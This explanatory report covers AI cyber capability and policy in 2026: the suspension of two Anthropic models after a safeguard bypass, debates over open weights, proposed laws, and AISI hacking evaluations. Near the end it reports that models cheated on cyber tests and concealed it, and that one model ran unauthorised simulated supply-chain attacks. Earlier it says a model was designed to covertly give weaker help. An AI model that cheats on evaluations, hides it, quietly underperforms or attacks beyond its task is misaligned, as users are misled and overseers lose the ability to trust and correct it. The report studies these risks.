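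Provos published the essay in June 2026, days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government's order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no easy way to apply it only to them, so it turned both models off for all customers. Provos cites reports by Axios and the Wall Street Journal that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, prompted the order by showing officials that its researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the episode as a warning against depending on a few American providers.

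This is good evidence that customers can lose access overnight, but here a government took it away. Anthropic objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Open-weight models would have kept running on customers' machines after such an order, but a government can still forbid businesses to use them, as some US officials were considering for Chinese models a month later.

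Provos gives a better example of a company misusing its position. Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to give weaker help, without telling the user, with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic changed course within days, and it now openly sends such requests to an Opus model. Although the safeguards on cybersecurity requests were visible from the start, Provos keeps Fable away from important code because customers could not detect hidden weakening if Anthropic introduced it again. This is a serious worry for security teams, which need to know whether a model that reports no flaws has checked the code properly.

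He also doubts that restricting a single model achieves much. In his own experiments, open-weight models found new vulnerabilities from start to finish, and he concludes that the ability comes mainly from what he calls orchestration, roughly the scaffold. If he is right, the June order took Fable away from law-abiding customers, while anyone who downloads open weights still has the capability. But security teams shut out of Glasswing could also build a good scaffold around an open model, so being excluded would hurt them less.

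Provos defends using closed models to write code, which people can review and keep. He also accepts them for evaluation and red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses). Those last two uses are close to what Glasswing's partners do with Mythos. He mainly objects to services that stop working or behave differently when a vendor changes its model.

Open weights also leave users dependent on whoever publishes the next version. Provos acknowledges that most recent progress in open models comes from China, and he calls a European alternative "a hope more than a plan". Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, which shows that developers can stop releasing them. If releases stopped, users could keep the versions they had, but those would gradually fall behind the attackers' tools.

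### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Some early warnings about Mythos were extreme. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack major infrastructure (quoted in Newport, *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, thought this alarm was premature. The day after the announcement, he pointed out in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had turned off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it cannot easily harm the rest of the machine. Mythos therefore had an easier job than a real attacker. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that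 Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

Marcus discounts the Mythos results because the test was too easy, but his evidence for open models also comes from a simplified test. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he wrote that he had not used the model and called his judgements bets. His point about sandboxing was fair, but it is less reassuring about later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which broke into a hardened browser.

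Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) found in May that people in cybersecurity had reacted more calmly than governments, and that some considered the wider response overblown. Mythos's first month was quiet, but Anthropic had kept the model from almost everyone. The quiet could mean that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic claimed, or that the restriction worked.

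Many experts who think the Mythos announcement was less of a turning point still take the threat seriously. Scientific American found experts divided over whether Mythos was a major break or an expected step on an "already troubling path". The security technologist Bruce Schneier considers the capability real. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he stresses that the model found flaws that thousands of developers had missed and turned them into exploits without expert guidance.

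In a podcast interview in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. He compared the company to a seller who says he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers you a shelter for $100 million, but only if he picks you as a customer. Altman also said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group.

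At first, Glasswing's partners received free credits rather than paying for access. Altman conceded that some safety concerns are legitimate and that very dangerous models will need to be released differently. That same month, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber in much the same way.

Critics who don't run a rival company have made the same charge. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls the GPT-2 episode and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though it also calls the company's evidence on Mythos "unsettling". In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, Om Malik (2026) writes that a mythos is a story people receive and do not verify, and he thinks Anthropic wants the public to accept its warnings the same way. The hashes that Anthropic published only partly answer his objection, and only once the repairs are made.

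The claim that the danger is exaggerated also weakens the argument that defenders need access. If Mythos is only slightly better than models anyone can use, a company outside Glasswing loses little by waiting. The company would be badly exposed without Mythos only if the model gave its users a large advantage, and a general release would offer attackers the same advantage. This doesn't affect Hugging Face's complaint, which was about models already on sale.

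### Amodei's reply on open weights

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered accusations of this kind in a statement that Anthropic published in late July, days after the open letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that banning American companies from using them would protect firms like his from competition, but said it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

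His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. Open weights do matter to his second worry, that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Developers find it very difficult to put guardrails on an open-weight model or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after publication.

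Researchers outside Anthropic agree that people can remove an open model's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions with the refusals removed, but the count doesn't measure how many of them are good at hacking. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that carefully selecting training data makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering, but that a fairly small amount of retraining still defeats current protections. Amodei sees some promise in newer training methods, including some researched by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

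The loss of monitoring is harder to replace. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, then banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees.

The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the original developer loses control, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, so relying on a few of them for advanced AI creates single points of failure. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

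They still disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. The signatories expect it to, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. His example is a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, when a defence would take years to develop and distribute. That example does not settle the question for hacking, because a software maker can sometimes write a patch within days, although installing it takes longer, as Copy Fail showed.

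Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He writes that the testing would have to be global and include China to work. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". With an open-weight model, that evidence would come only after release, when the developer could no longer act. Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails his tests. If failure blocked publication, the rule would in effect ban the most dangerous open models, though not open weights as a category.

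## The case for letting governments decide

Restricted release and open weights both leave the first decision to the developer. A third position is that no company should decide alone who receives a model that can hack, because a bad decision harms people who had no say in it. Amodei, who runs a company that makes such models, supports this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He compares the strongest models to aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He wants rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

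Voluntary limits protect the public only while every leading developer keeps to them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei argued in November that one company's failure could put everyone at risk even if most others behaved well. Outside testing organisations also lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman quoted in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The law and security site Just Security expects many organisations to move to the few large providers with early access to the strongest models, which would leave those providers responsible for much of the world's defence.

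### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped the release of two models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. On 2 June President Donald Trump had issued an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme, under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

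On 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence for particular items. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

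Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers whose findings prompted the order got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but the comparison comes from a company affected by the order.

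The White House presented the order as temporary. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible, InfoQ (2026) reported. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first.

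Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards too, the order looks like an overreaction to a narrow gap, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the test results.

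The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, describe conditions on detecting security risks, collaborating on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic's own list has four commitments:

- to give designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
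- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Lutnick described the aim more broadly, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

The department's legal authority was untested. The department relied on a 2018 export-control law and on rules against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown writes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had long said in published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees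 in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

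- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

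If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however easy it is to use. The scale measures the danger that a jailbreak adds, and an attacker who could get the same result from a public tool gains nothing by tricking Fable. For the gain to count as zero, Riegler and colleagues require the public tool to produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help.

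Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 as well, so a government that followed the scale would have had no reason to act. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how others define the baseline. The scale also becomes less reliable as models improve, because if several developers sell capable models with poor safeguards, each can point to the others and score its own jailbreaks at 0, even though the public is in more danger than before.

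### Powers that exist now

The European Union has the clearest legal power over these models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Riegler and colleagues explain that the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model and evaluate it, and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. But officials still have to decide how much danger justifies a restriction, and the disagreement over Fable 5 showed how hard the danger is to measure.

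The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and gives the US government no such power. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

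A company can therefore refuse the US government's voluntary tests, but it had to obey the June directive at once. American officials can request tests or ban exports, but they have no ordinary procedure for examining a model and deciding whether it may go on sale.

### Proposals for a law

Several proposals would create such a procedure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. Amodei then published a broader outline on 30 November.

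| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could block one | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | In dispute | When it judges certain advanced models unsafe; the company could go to court | No published text (September) |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | When the developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations, unless the review runs late | In committee (November) |
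| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | When a federal judge agrees that it poses a near-term risk of very large harm | Private draft (November) |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed private testers | When the risk is unacceptable, including during training and internal use | Essay (30 November) |

It is unclear whether the Senate bill would cover hacking. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. The American AI Security Act explicitly covers serious cyber threats and gives the NSA 30 days for a review, with a possible 30-day extension.

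Amodei's November outline has five parts. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could stop it at any of those stages. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. The law could stop the training or use of models above set levels of capability until safety and security had caught up.

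Amodei's June essay focused on release. The newer plan takes into account that a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, as attacks by models under test showed over the summer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers training pauses to limits on computing power because a pause gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was needed. Anthropic adopted some of these measures itself and delayed its next model.

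Some critics want far more. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. His own plan met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

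None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled. The Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and may try to pass a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which Amodei now considers insufficient.

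### Hasty or political decisions

The June directive is also the best evidence against giving governments this power. Riegler and colleagues write that restriction was the only tool available and that governments and companies improvised under time pressure. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei would limit the power to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. These limits address much of the objection, but they would slow the government down. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model, and no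 other agency could suspend one. This would protect a developer from another order like June's. But if a jailbreak did give attackers something new, they could keep using it until the judge ruled.

A quick and fair decision does not help if officials control the wrong thing. Riegler and colleagues argue that the Amazon finding described a whole system, a model given a particular prompt for a particular task. They consider restricting dangerous models necessary but not sufficient, because some of the hacking ability comes from the scaffold, which people can build around a weaker, unrestricted model.

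### Allies that depend on American models

A US decision affects people who cannot vote in US elections. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to the strongest models is a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days, even from allies.

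The partial return of Mythos 5 also followed national lines. On 26 June the US government approved access for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including international ones. A foreign hospital or power company in Glasswing could have used the model to find flaws in early June, then lost access before finishing repairs.

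Woodward and Rogoyski don't think the loss is a security disaster yet. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organisations can fix without an advanced model. They expect the dependence to become more dangerous as models improve.

Few countries can escape it by building their own models. The cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, pool resources with their neighbours and keep investing in ordinary security. They also suggest open-weight models as insurance, but warn that this option is politically risky. Most of the leading open models are Chinese,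 and a bill in Congress would bar those from US government devices.

A guarantee of access would have limited value if the US government could suspend it at any time by citing national security. The guarantee would have to bind the government as well as Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot commit the government to it.

### Competition with China

The Trump administration's main objection is that strict rules would slow American developers and let China catch up. InfoCom reports that Trump has used this argument to support lighter regulation and has played down wider worries about AI. His government has not followed this reasoning consistently, since the June directive cut off customers worldwide from two of the country's most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

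Amodei accepts that the American lead matters and proposes to protect it by slowing China down. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese users from reaching data centres remotely, and act against distillation. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills to strengthen controls on chips and equipment.

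He estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly a sixth to a half of that lead. That is an upper limit for one generation of models, because developers could continue other research during the wait. But the losses could add up over several generations if Chinese developers did not accept a similar delay and the export controls failed.

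### Rules shaped by the largest firms

Large companies sometimes favour regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic's proposals mostly avoid this. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A company can also help itself by proposing a high threshold for government action. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident has done that much harm. Officials could act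 before the harm happened, but they would find such a risk hard to prove in court. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that Politico obtained the confidential draft in October and that an Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies".

The draft would also override some state laws on AI risk, but in his November essay Amodei proposed letting states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Either Anthropic changed its position within weeks, or it privately asked for less than its chief executive had publicly proposed.

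Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. Under its June commitments, Anthropic will provide computing power for government tests, supply its own tests and assign staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. CAISI probably learns more about the models this way than it could alone, but its ability to contradict Anthropic then depends partly on Anthropic's resources.

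## How capable the models are at attack

A law that lets officials block a dangerous model only works if somebody can measure the danger. Most public measurements come from staged attacks, in which testers build a target, have a model attack it and record how far it gets. The UK's AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, starting with questions in a chat window and moving on to hacking puzzles and simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gives models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters. Its results therefore show what a model can do for someone who has bypassed the safeguards, which is usually more than it will do for an ordinary subscriber.

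### Expert-level exercises

The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges. Each tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, in a self-contained system. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. In 2023 the best models managed apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. Expert-level tasks typically call for more than ten years.

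No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A second AISI report, published on 30 April 2026 and cited by Riegler and colleagues, put GPT-5.5's success rate at 71.4% and Mythos Preview's at 68.6%. GPT-5.5's score falls between the two Mythos Preview scores, so the exercises can't establish which model is more capable.

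Capture-the-flag tests may soon be unable to distinguish between the leading models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that these tests may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly everything. A high score also doesn't show whether a model can combine its skills in a real intrusion, which takes dozens of steps across many machines and can end with a single failure.

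### A simulated company network

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test how capable models are at attack. The range simulates a company network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Glasswing partners pay once their credits run out, an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many of the tokens the model wrote. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the testers tell the model whether it has completed the whole task, but give it no hints about partial progress.

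Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10. For GPT-5.5, AISI's report of 30 April gives 2 of 10, according to Riegler and colleagues, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives 3 of 10. The last column below shows the range of true success rates consistent with each result, calculated as an exact 95% confidence interval.

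| Model | Full takeovers | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, April report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 7%, it would still finish three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If its true rate were 65%, it would finish three or fewer times about as often. The results are therefore consistent both with a model that rarely succeeds and with one that usually does.

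The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also less certain than it looks. If both versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine takeovers at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. Another sign that the newer version is better is that it solved AISI's other range, an industrial simulation called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version never solved it.

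The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of takeovers because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. AISI reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Six extra steps is a substantial gain, but the steps differ in difficulty, and a model that stops at step 22 has not taken over the network.

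More attempts would narrow these intervals, but only for this network. A model might do much better or worse on a network with different software and flaws, and AISI had only two ranges when it published these results.

### What the ranges leave out

The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

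Defenders matter more in a long attack, because every step gives them another chance to notice it. If they had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a model that never failed for any other reason would finish only about one attempt in five. The 5% is an illustration, and AISI's results give no basis for a real figure. An attacker who can make many attempts may accept a low success rate.

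Real networks can be easier to attack than a cyber range in some ways. In RAND's own tests, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same system. A company that has only partly cleaned up after one intrusion could leave a similar shortcut for the next intruder.

AISI also gives its models less help than a determined attacker could. Its scaffold is simple, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget increasingly understate what the best models can do. They point out that low-budget results still matter because they show what an attacker with little money could achieve.

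A failure can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring, defensive software and a live response to attacks. Two OpenAI models later succeeded in a hardened range, but even that range had no human defenders.

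### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI uses 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed four times out of five at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection.

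AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *h* minutes grows to *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, so the horizon would almost triple in a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. The research non-profit METR runs similar tests on general software tasks, and AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon there doubles every 4.2 months.

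Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a doubling time of 4.7 months would give about 45 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

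The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But the institute timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the six longest tasks, on which any claim about the newest models depends.

AISI also limits each of these attempts to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for the ranges. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the resulting doubling time describes models working on a small budget.

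### Tests of exploit writing

ExploitBench tests one part of an attack, turning software flaws into working exploits. The test runs in a controlled environment, and the score is the share of attack goals the model achieves. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites results published by CAISI, in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1.

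This gap is much wider than in the expert-level exercises, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal. The two tests measure different skills, so Mythos may have been better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits but not at hacking puzzles generally. A single ranking of "cyber capability" would hide that difference.

By September 2026 the best reported score was 100%, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Plushcap's summary of the article adds that such benchmarks use known flaws, some of which the model may have learned about in training. OpenAI's test environment also differed from those of outside testers. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that Astra can exploit any flaw, and it is only roughly comparable with CAISI's results for earlier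 models.

Anthropic's exploit test for Mythos Preview used the Firefox browser with its sandboxing turned off, a weakness in the test that Gary Marcus had pointed out. Five months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had attacked a browser, escaped its sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. Astra also combined several flaws in the hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

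These results are stronger than any benchmark score because the model faced real defences built into the software, but they are OpenAI's account of its own model. According to the summary on Plushcap, independent testers found that Astra solved harder challenges than its predecessor but could not compromise fully hardened targets in some of their tests. Both findings can be true, since a model can break one hardened product and fail against another.

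### Models that break the rules of a test

A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task. Nobody had told the models to cheat. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

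The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest rate. If Mythos Preview cheated at a similar rate in the expert-level exercises, cheating that AISI detected could explain at most about eight of the 73 percentage points, though undetected cheating could explain more. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, so cheating probably does not account for the general rise in scores.

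In September AISI published a related test of whether a model attacks things outside its assignment. According to the summary on AISI's blog, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and no real organisation was at risk.

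The same two models had ranked in the opposite order on OpenAI's own decoy test, where Astra never went after the decoys, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

AISI's test also measures skill and willingness together. Sol may have completed fewer attacks because it attempted fewer or because more of its attempts failed, and the completion rate doesn't separate the two. Either way, the test shows that Astra can carry out a supply-chain attack in a simulation without being asked to.

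### How much of the ability belongs to the model

All these tests measure a model working inside a scaffold, so they can't show how much of the skill comes from the model itself. Restricting the model achieves less when more of the skill comes from the scaffold.

Riegler and colleagues tried to measure the two separately. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different kind, along with safe uses of risky functions to expose any tool that only searches for suspicious words. Then they tested a very small open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size.

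In the first configuration, several copies of the model read the code with the help of pattern-matching rules. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program strange inputs until it crashes, started from examples that the researchers had prepared by hand. This configuration found all nine planted flaws. For the second configuration, the researchers removed the rules, the prepared examples and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model then pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine flaws, and named the right kind of flaw for only one of them. None of the inputs it wrote triggered any of the flaws.

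The weak model contributed little to the scaffold's results. The rules and prepared examples accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system had already found the only one credited to the model's own reading. The experiment is good evidence that a single score for a whole system can overstate the model's ability by including work done by ordinary security tools.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about real networks. The researchers knew where the flaws were and revised the system over five versions while testing it on the same small program. Real software can have millions of lines of code, and nobody knows in advance how many flaws it contains. An intruder also has to choose a target, obtain passwords, move between machines and avoid notice, and the researchers tested none of these steps. Riegler and colleagues accept that their result does not generalise. They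 never varied the size of the model, so they cannot say whether a larger one would have found the flaws without help.

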